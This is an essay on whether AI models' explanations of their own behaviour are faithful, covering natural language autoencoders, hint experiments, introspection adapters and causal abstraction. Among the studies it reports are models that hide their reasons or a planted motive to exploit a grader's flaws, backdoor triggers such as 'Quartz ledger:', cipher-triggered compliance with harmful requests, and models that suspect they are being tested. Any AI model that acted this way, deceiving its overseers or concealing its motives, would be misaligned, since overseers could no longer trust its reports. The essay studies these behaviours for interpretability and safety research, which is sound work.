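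A vector made from a text about mice may simply make the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and then a user asked it for a random odd number. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA text did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and steered the model with the difference between the vectors made from the two versions. Opus gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random vector. The edit contained no odd numbers for the model to copy, so the result is better evidence that the text had picked up a cause of the choice. However, small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus gives even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

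### Invented details

NLA texts often make false statements about the prompt. The one for the carrot couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. These confabulations were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning, even though the reconstructions had become much more accurate.

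Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims in NLA texts and check them against the prompts. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. False claims were usually still related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the texts for several neighbouring tokens, so the researchers give more weight to themes and repeated claims than to single details.

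They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the prompt worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. The results for single claims were noisy. Šekrst and Geld take the results as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, not to whether it is true. For example, the name of the wrong Korean king still moves the reconstruction towards Korean history. When a verbalizer can identify the subject only roughly, adding a specific guess may therefore improve the reconstruction, which would explain why training didn't reduce the false details.

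Anyone with the prompt can catch mistakes of this kind, but mistakes about what the model was computing are harder to detect. The deletion test didn't cover any claims about the model's computation. Šekrst and Geld propose that researchers always publish the error rate for the claims they can check, and assume that claims about the model's processing are wrong at least as often.

### Identifying an activation and explaining it

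Šekrst and Geld's main argument, in their October 2026 paper, is that a text only has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it, while a good explanation also has to describe what the activation does. This argument would apply even if every detail in an NLA text were correct.

An NLA text might claim that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to locate the activation. If so, deleting the second would not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing the second with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

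Their other example returns to the Dallas prompt. Two texts describe the activation that represents Texas, one as "the state where Dallas is" and the other as "the Lone Star State". If the reconstructor recovers only what they have in common, Texas, both texts get the same score. Both are true of Texas, but only the first explains part of how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld admit that this is idealised, since a real activation holds more than Texas and the two phrases would not reconstruct it equally well.

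The edit experiments look like a reply to this. Changing "reward" to "penalty" changes what the text claims about the model's situation, and the model's behaviour changed accordingly. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but say it doesn't vindicate the reconstruction score. The new word made the reconstructor produce a different activation, which shows that the word specifies one. To find out what that activation does, the researchers steered the model and observed the output, so the evidence came from an intervention, as it did in the Dallas case.

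Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the experiment as evidence of the model's underlying belief about what it would be rewarded for. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the model may have reacted to the added vector as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The activation could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the edit would have the same effect in each case.

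The objection is right about what a high FVE proves, but it is less damaging when an activation's role helps distinguish it from other activations. An activation that holds a planned rhyme probably differs from one that merely follows the word "rabbit", so a text that mentions the plan may lead to a better reconstruction. But the score would improve because the word "plan" helped the reconstructor, and someone would still have to check that the activation worked as a plan. Similarly, the judge who wants to know why a model predicted reoffending might learn from such a text that the model represented previous convictions, but would need a further check to learn whether the prediction depended on them.

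Šekrst and Geld suggest editing a single clause about what an activation does, then running the original and edited text through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score is no evidence for that clause, and researchers should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behavior matches the clause. This takes less work than the Dallas experiment, in which people had to find and group the features first.

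### Did the pressure change the answer?

*Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome* (Sood, August 2026) examines a causal question that people would want an NLA to answer. Sood put questions to two small open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family. Each model answered every question twice, once without pressure and once with pressure towards a particular option, such as an invented person who preferred option C or a statement that most people had chosen it. If the answer switched to the favoured option, Sood counted the model as swayed.

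The NLA read the activation at the last token of the prompt containing the pressure, just before the model replied. Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words in the NLA texts and measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case of one kind higher than a randomly chosen case of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

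On questions from international opinion surveys, the texts revealed which way the pressure pointed, with an AUROC of at least 0.81 where there was enough data to measure it. They revealed the answer the model was about to give at 0.98 or better. But they contained hardly any information about whether the pressure had changed the answer:

| Pressure | From the answer alone | From the NLA text | From the activation |
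|---|---|---|---|
| An invented person's opinion | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.683 |
| "Most people chose this" | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.859 |

The last column comes from a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. For the second kind of pressure, a probe restricted to a single dimension still reached 0.765. So the activation held information that predicted whether the model had been swayed, and that information was missing from the text. Sood notes that the probe had the advantage of being trained on this exact question.

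The probe may have detected something that correlates with being swayed, such as how undecided the model was, rather than the influence itself. The pressure changed the answer only if the model would have answered differently without it, and the model doesn't have to compute that to reply. Sood could label the cases only by running the model a second time without the pressure, which anyone with access to the model can also do.

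Sood suspects that the cause is the NLA's training objective, because information about the influence doesn't help the reconstructor. When Sood tested this, adding a true sentence about whether the user's opinion had moved the model helped the reconstruction no more than adding a false one, and both made it worse than an unrelated sentence did. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, but the test used a different set of questions, in which users stated their views before asking about 32 controversial claims. On those questions, the NLA texts already predicted fairly well whether the model had been swayed (0.83 to 0.92), so an extra sentence may have had little to add. Sood attributes the higher scores to similar wording across the questions and to how often the pressure worked (47% of the time).

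The study is small and leaves out the larger NLAs, for models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, because they didn't fit on Sood's hardware. The word classifier could also have missed information that a careful reader would find. Using a language model as the reader didn't solve this problem. When Sood planted a unique word in the text for every swayed case, the model correctly told swayed from unswayed cases only 43% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma. Researchers often use language models to grade texts like these, but a grader's failure to find information is weak evidence that the information is missing.

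### Reading the activation or guessing from the prompt

If an NLA text only repeats what the prompt contains, the user could have read the prompt instead. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, raise this problem for two older methods for translating activations. By "privileged" they mean information available only from inside the model. Patchscopes inserts an activation into another run of a language model, with a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. Researchers now often call such models activation oracles.

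Earlier studies had tested LIT and Patchscopes on facts such as the currency of the United States. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary model the same questions with the original text but no activations. On average over six kinds of fact, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it got 64% right. LIT also got 64%, and Patchscopes got 38%. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a method reads anything from the activations beyond what is in the input text.

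In a harder test, Li and colleagues trained a model on invented people with invented favourite foods, sports and drinks, then gave its activations to translators that had not been trained on these people. Neither of the two translation methods produced a single correct answer. In another version, the people had realistic names but shuffled attributes, so names no longer went with the expected country or food. The translators' answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the model had learned. Finally, they trained only the translator on invented people and gave it activations from a model that had never learned about them. The translator still answered correctly 12 to 50% of the time, depending on the question, although some of those answers would be luck because each question had ten or fewer possible answers.

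These results show that a translator's description of an activation may include information that came from the translator instead. They are weaker evidence that the activations held facts the translators missed. In a follow-up experiment, a linear probe on the activations did about as well as LIT, which suggests the facts were hard to find by any method.

Li and colleagues didn't test NLAs, which differ from the methods they tested in two relevant ways. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the two have much the same knowledge, and it is rewarded during training for text that matches one particular activation. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full prompt would probably do well on all five of their tests too. Cases where the text contained something that wasn't in the prompt are better evidence.

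In one such case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The prompt contained the word "vodka", which might have suggested Russian, but the NLA texts mentioned Russian before that word, well before the reply. The model also still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The researchers guessed that some training examples had paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and later found such examples. In another case, they rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the calculator's result, and a separate method that traces features through the model supported this.

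Unlike NLAs, activation oracles let researchers ask about the thing they want to know, but the question also gives the oracle a cue for making up an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by about ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented a story about memorable brand names. Starting from an NLA worked better than starting with no preparation, but training the model to reproduce the words just before an activation took less compute and often worked about as well.

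### What Anthropic uses the texts for

Anthropic uses NLAs mainly to look for things that a model represents but doesn't write, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, reports signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. The signs tended to become rarer when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and they became more common when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only registered an artificial-looking prompt would have passed the same checks. The checks support the claim that the texts track some difference between tests and real use, but they can't establish whether that difference is a belief.

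The company also had AI agents investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The model had learned from a made-up research paper about supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, and it exploited them. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Li and colleagues' concern applies here, because the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the same model and had the made-up paper in its own weights. This hardly matters for finding the motive, since the verbalizer's knowledge came from the model under investigation, but it would matter for determining whether the motive had affected a particular answer. However, the texts from an NLA trained at a later layer never mentioned the grading system, which suggests that the texts did depend on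 the activations.

Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, which limits how widely anyone can use NLAs. The researchers consider it impractical to cover every token in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. Each description also covers only one layer at one position. It can mention that the model has 491 ready, but it can't explain how the model calculated 491 or how several layers worked together.

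When Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026, it described them as a method that "does speak for itself", but warned that the explanations can be wrong and said it tries to confirm them by other means. Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so the team now puts more effort into work that can improve safety within 18 months. Translating activations into text has turned out to be more tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

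## Whether missing reasons are unsayable or only unsaid

When an explanation leaves out a cause, the omission shows a limit of language only if no sentence could have stated that cause. Many experiments show models omitting or misstating their reasons, but this alone doesn't show that the reasons can't be put into words. One way to check is to see whether someone else can state the missing cause, as researchers could when a model added 36 and 59. If they can, it is worth testing whether the model could have stated it too, perhaps after some training.

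### Following a hint

In a hint experiment, researchers give a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once plain and once with a hint towards a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's chain of thought includes this cause.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

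The missing reason is a short sentence, "I followed the hint". DeepSeek-R1 could clearly produce sentences like this, because it sometimes did. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which the same model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, a difference that a limit of language would not explain.

Young's own experiment tested 12 open-weight models, most of them from late 2025 and early 2026, on 498 questions. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Others claimed that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, put an answer key in the question's metadata, said what the automatic grader expected, or offered an answer from a stolen key. These hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In 69.7% of those runs, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought showed that the answer depended on the hint.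 The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the hints, it was lowest for the supposed earlier conversation (35.5%) and highest for the stolen key (79.4%).

These figures depend heavily on how researchers count acknowledgements. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 study, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the acknowledgement rate was 53.9% according to the judge but 97.3% with a method that first searched for phrases like "the professor believes". A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then argues for the same answer on other grounds would count as acknowledgement in the search, but the judge might not count it.

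Young also searched for such keywords separately in the models' chains of thought and final answers. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. This shows that the words were often available to the models but didn't appear in their answers. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but that goes too far because the prompt asked them to select an answer and didn't ask for their reasons.

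A chain of thought that omits the hint may still contain only true statements about what else affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues on similar grounds that such a chain can be faithful. In the terms used here, the hint experiments mainly measure completeness.

### Training models to report their reasons

If models leave out reasons that they could state, training should help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this with hints as short as "Hint: A". They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. Removing the hint changed the answer in about half the cases, but before training on this task, the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. They then trained it on examples that included the correct outcome.

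In another task, the model had to predict the effect of an intervention on its activations. For example, the researchers replaced part of the activation for "Paris is the capital of" with the corresponding part for "Rome is the capital of", and asked whether the output would change from France to something else. They also trained a Llama model of the same size to answer these questions about Qwen. The table shows how often each model got the whole answer right:

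| Question about Qwen3-8B | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained | Llama, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens without the hint? | 8.9% | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| What happens if this activation changes? | 5.0% | 64.0% | 54.1% |

So most of the missing reports could have been given. It is less clear that Qwen succeeded by inspecting its own workings. A copy of Qwen can predict how Qwen would answer the question without a hint, which gives it an advantage over Llama even if it has no information about how the hint works.

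In a third task, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what activates individual features in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than a Qwen model of similar size did, and on complete activations it also clearly beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But its close relative Llama-3-8B did about as well, so the advantage seems to come more from having similar activations than from being the same model.

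Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested something closer to tacit knowledge. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, each with hidden preferences. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat, and each flat had five attributes. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth chose the flat with the higher score:

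score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each w is a weight and each x is the flat's value on that attribute. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for floor area and −60 for ceiling height, and two flats differ only on these attributes. The first has a value of 1 on both, so it scores 80 − 60 = 20. The second has 0.5 for floor area and 0 for ceiling height, so it scores 40 − 0 = 40, and Macbeth chooses it even though it is smaller and has a lower ceiling.

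The models were trained on 50 choices per character but never saw the weights. The researchers estimated the weights each model was using from new choices, and in separate conversations asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training on choices, the models' reports barely correlated with these weights, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result.

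The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports about preferences the models already had also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. The best correlation anyone has found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's tastes. In either case, the models put into words a numerical preference they had seen only in examples, and practice made their descriptions more accurate.

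A similar method works for some behaviours that a model has learned to deny. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a Llama model and trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. They then added the adapter to 56 models from another project. These models had hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and had learned not to confess them. With the adapter, 50 of them described their behaviour correctly at least some of the time. In a smaller model, adding just one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly brings out information the models already have in usable form.

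### Noticing an injected concept

A model's report can be correct without depending on the state it describes. For example, a model may say that it is a transformer only because it learned the sentence in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore requires a report to be accurate and to change if the internal state changes. The state's influence on the report must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also register the state internally before reporting it, so a model that says an injected word without first registering it doesn't count. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

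To test whether a model's reports depend on its internal states, Lindsey added a vector for a known concept to a Claude model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. A typical prompt, printed in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), states that thoughts will be injected on half of the trials. In one trial with a vector for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

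With the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They usually failed even though the concept had an ordinary word. Some of these failures may come from how companies train models to behave, since several older Claude models were reluctant to take part in the tests, and versions trained not to refuse requests did better.

Lindsey also found that a report can depend on an internal state and still be false. In one test, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional, although it had never chosen it.

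### Using an explanation to predict other answers

Hint experiments only work on models whose answers are changed by hints, which happens less often with newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid this problem with a test called counterfactual simulatability. It scores an explanation by how well a reader can use it to predict the model's answers to altered inputs. For example, if the explanation attributes a diagnosis to the patient's age, a reader should expect that a different age could change the diagnosis.

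The reader makes two predictions, one without the explanation and one with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also uses these two rounds, because a reader may be able to guess the answer from the question alone. Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

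Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions were about predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will resign, and the two questions in a pair usually differed in one or two facts. Five other language models acted as readers of the explanations. Explanations helped these readers for every model tested, with gains of 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and models as readers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

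Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a gain of only 78%. The model's actual gain was 36%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. A short explanation, "I would rather spare the women", would have let readers predict both choices.

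An outsider could have supplied most of the useful content in these explanations, without the model's special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 34.2% to 31.2% for the Qwen family, and by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points for the other families. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's observers could guess the reasons that participants gave.

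An explanation can also score well while describing the wrong mechanism. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook account of addition would lead readers to the right predictions, even though the model doesn't add that way.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied the idea to ordinary conversations. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in a model's replies, edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measured how often the behaviour recurred. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code. In 26 of 30 replies, it claimed that a function called with the numbers 10 and 2 returned values from 2 to 9, when the right range was 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. The names misled the model about what the code did, and that cause can be stated in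 a sentence.

The agent found thousands of such explanations. Karvonen and colleagues used the experiments behind them to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new conversations and also on hint questions, which the training hadn't included. The improvement didn't come from special access to themselves, because when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. Li and colleagues found a clear advantage for self-explanation, but their tasks depended more on details that a copy of the model can compute.

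Training models to write the whole explanation worked less well. Only the larger of two models became better at saying when a hint had influenced it. On other conversations, the new explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong. One possible reason is that the training material included explanations written by an agent. The researchers could check whether an edit changed the behaviour, but they expected many of these explanations to be partly wrong.

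They also gave a reader tools that describe activations, including an NLA, and found that its predictions did not improve. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. A sentence like "The names caused the mistake" is easy to write, so its absence is a shortcoming of the tool.

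### What models still fail to report

Even with the adapter built by Shenoy and colleagues, one model left some causes of its behaviour unreported. It had learned dozens of habits that all served to get high scores from a reward model, the system that grades answers during training. The model reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never reported their shared purpose. The researchers had trained the adapter to name a single behaviour per model, so it had little training in finding a reason common to several.

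The adapter also makes models report behaviours they don't have, often ones from its own training examples. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested it on seven behaviours planted in Qwen3-14B. Its rate of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero, and where it was zero, more than 95% of the reports described some other behaviour. Their own method produced some correct reports for all seven and roughly halved the false ones, but it needs the data used to plant the behaviour. A report could also count as correct without naming the condition that triggers the behaviour. For a model that switched to French after a certain rare token, reporting the switch to French was enough.

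That condition, the trigger, is the hardest part to report. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested, and nothing in its ordinary behaviour reveals that phrase.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, planted thousands of behaviours of this kind. One model brought up basketball whenever a message began with "Your SEP code is 432", and other models had other topics and codes. An adapter trained to report the topic was nearly always close to the truth, scoring 4.76 out of 5 on average for one model. Adapters trained to report the three-digit code instead never got it right in 100 tests on each of five models,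 which is no better than guessing.

Language could easily express the answer, since a three-digit code carries about 10 bits and takes three words to say. Goel and colleagues suggest, partly speculating, that recognising a trigger is easier than producing it. They compare this to a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. A program can check a password by comparing hashes, without containing the password.

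A result from Shenoy and colleagues suggests that models may also omit triggers because they never learned to write them. Some of their models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, most of these models reported that they would comply, but none mentioned the cipher. Its name had appeared only in users' messages during training, so the models had learned to respond to it but not to write it. Triggers usually appear in users' messages too. If that is why models omit them, different training might help, and *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) aims to make models state their own triggers.

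People may also find a trigger that the model can't report. Anyone who knows the form of Goel and colleagues' codes can try all thousand of them, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* claims that a planted phrase can be read from the weights. If a network worked like a hash function, finding a long trigger could take longer than anyone has. The obstacle would be the search, since the trigger would still be short enough to write down and researchers could accurately describe the check that the network performs.

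The cases that Karvonen and colleagues removed from their tests are better candidates for a real limit. In these cases, a small change to a prompt can change the name of a story's main character from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. Researchers can accurately report that a particular change had this effect, but Karvonen and colleagues don't expect such effects to be predictable from anything people can currently put into words. If the name depends on thousands of tiny influences with no common pattern, a complete account may have to list them all. Because the tests left these cases out, the results don't show how common they are.

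## Whether an explanation can be faithful and incomplete

Nobody could read a list of thousands of tiny influences, so any usable explanation has to leave most of them out. Philosophers who study explanation have mostly accepted such omissions, while some computer scientists think leaving things out makes an explanation untrustworthy.

### Parts of an ideal text

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, imagines an ideal explanatory text for every event. It would trace all the event's causes back through time, at every level of detail, and include the laws that connect them. Nobody could write it out, and it might be infinitely long. But if someone hears that a Geiger counter is clicking because it is near a rock containing uranium, they learn something true about the ideal text, even though the sentence leaves out radioactive decay and how the counter works. For Railton,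 an explanation is better the more questions about the ideal text it helps people answer correctly.

Railton distinguishes this kind of information from Shannon's, since a television test pattern takes a lot of channel capacity to transmit but conveys almost nothing. Railton's standard is also very permissive. Even the statement "The ideal text contains more than a hundred words" counts as slightly explanatory, though it ranks near the bottom of the scale.

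Even a full printout of a network's arithmetic would be incomplete by Railton's standard, because his ideal text also includes higher-level facts, such as the fact that some of the numbers represent Texas.

Some partial explanations show why the missing details don't matter. The exact state of a gas depends on where every molecule started, but the gas will spend most of its time near equilibrium from almost any starting point. This explains why the gas is near equilibrium without giving the molecules' starting positions, and it also shows why they aren't needed.

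David Lewis took a similar view in *Causal Explanation* (1986), where he argued that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A car crash might have happened because of an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Someone who mentions only the tyre has still given true information about the crash, which might be enough for a mechanic but not for a road planner.

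Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) goes further and implies that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Because it was scarlet" is too specific an explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Yablo thinks a cause should be proportional to its effect, with no more detail than the effect required. By this standard, "the model's internal state represented Dallas as being in Texas" explains the answer "Austin" better than a list of 4,096 exact numbers would, as long as small changes to the numbers don't change the answer.

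Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that if faithfulness were all-or-nothing, a single counterexample would disqualify an explanation, and practically none would pass. They proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models and tasks or for particular groups of inputs.

### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this is too forgiving when the stakes are high. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) argues that an explanation that matched a model everywhere would be the model, so anything simpler must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of defendants, it is wrong about one in ten, and the judge can't tell which ones. Rudin would replace the model with one that people can read in full. One example is a rule list that predicts a new arrest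 for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as a secret commercial system that American courts used.

Rudin's advice is hard to fault where a short list works that well, but nobody has a rule list that can do what a chatbot does. The objection also assumes that an explanation is a small model with an answer for every input, as in Rao's theorem. But a sentence can explain a single case, as when "the road was icy" correctly explains one winter crash even though it doesn't apply to crashes in July.

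However, people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In an old joke, a ship's mate with a grudge writes in the log, "The captain was sober today." The entry is true, but readers will assume that the captain is usually drunk. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people make such inferences because they expect speakers to give as much information as the conversation needs.

Suppose the judge hears that the model predicted reoffending because of three previous convictions. The judge will probably assume that the prediction would have been different without them. If the defendant's age and address alone would have produced the same prediction, the judge is mistaken, even if the convictions contributed most to the score.

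### Three inputs and a threshold

A small invented network shows when such an assumption is safe. It has three inputs, a, b and c, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). It outputs "yes" when this score is above a threshold:

score = 3a + 2b + 0.5c

All three inputs are on, so the score is 5.5 and the output is "yes". Someone explains the output as "because of a". A reader would take this to mean that the network outputs "yes" when a is on and "no" when it is off. The table compares that prediction with the network's actual output at two thresholds.

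| a | b | c | Score | Predicted from "because of a" | Output at threshold 2.6 | Output at threshold 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 5.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| on | on | off | 5.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| on | off | on | 3.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| on | off | off | 3.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| off | on | on | 2.5 | no | no | **yes** |
| off | on | off | 2.0 | no | no | no |
| off | off | on | 0.5 | no | no | no |
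| off | off | off | 0.0 | no | no | no |

At a threshold of 2.6, the explanation predicts all eight outputs correctly, although it leaves out two of the three inputs. At 2.2, it predicts seven and fails when a is turned off and the other inputs stay the same, which is the first change a reader would try. A score of seven out of eight is therefore little reassurance, and a simulatability score can hide the same problem if the test questions rarely include the change that matters.

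At 2.2, a is enough by itself to produce "yes", and so are b and c together. Switching off any single input therefore leaves the output at "yes". A researcher who changed only one input at a time would conclude that none of them was a causal reason, even though the network outputs "no" when all three are off. To discover which inputs are enough, the researcher has to switch off several at once.

Real networks can behave the same way. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who found "backup" attention heads that take over when researchers switch off the heads that normally do the job. Someone who tested only the main heads might wrongly conclude that those heads had done nothing.

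The explanation would no longer mislead, even without naming b or c, if it included a bound, such as "a adds 3 to the score, and everything else together adds between 0 and 2.5." The reader could then work out that the score is between 3 and 5.5 when a is on, and between 0 and 2.5 when it is off. A threshold of 2.6 falls between these ranges, so nothing the explanation omits could have changed the output. If the threshold is 2.2, it falls inside the lower range, and the reader can see that the network might output "yes" without a.

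The explanation also needs a stated range of interventions. At 2.2, "because of a" is exactly right as long as b or c is off. But b and c were both on in the case being explained, so that range excludes the question the reader is most likely to ask.

An incomplete explanation can therefore be faithful if it includes the range of interventions it covers and a limit on how much the omitted factors could change the output within that range. An explanation for the judge might read: "Without the three convictions, the model would not have predicted reoffending, whatever the defendant's age and address. We did not test changes to anything else."

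### Approximate causal abstraction

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) formalizes this idea. It describes a system with two causal models, each with variables, an equation for each variable and a list of allowed interventions. Here the detailed model L is the network and the simpler model H is the explanation.

Two maps connect them. The map τ translates a complete state of the network into a state of the explanation, for example by turning thousands of numbers into "Texas". The map ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the explanation. Leaving aside a further map for inputs, H is an exact abstraction of L if, for every input u and every allowed intervention i:

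τ(L(u, i)) = H(u, ω(i))

Changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change first and working out the result from the explanation.

Explanations rarely fit this well, so Beckers and colleagues also allow for errors. Given a measure of distance d between two states of the explanation, H is an approximate abstraction with error α if:

max over u and i of d(τ(L(u, i)), H(u, ω(i))) ≤ α

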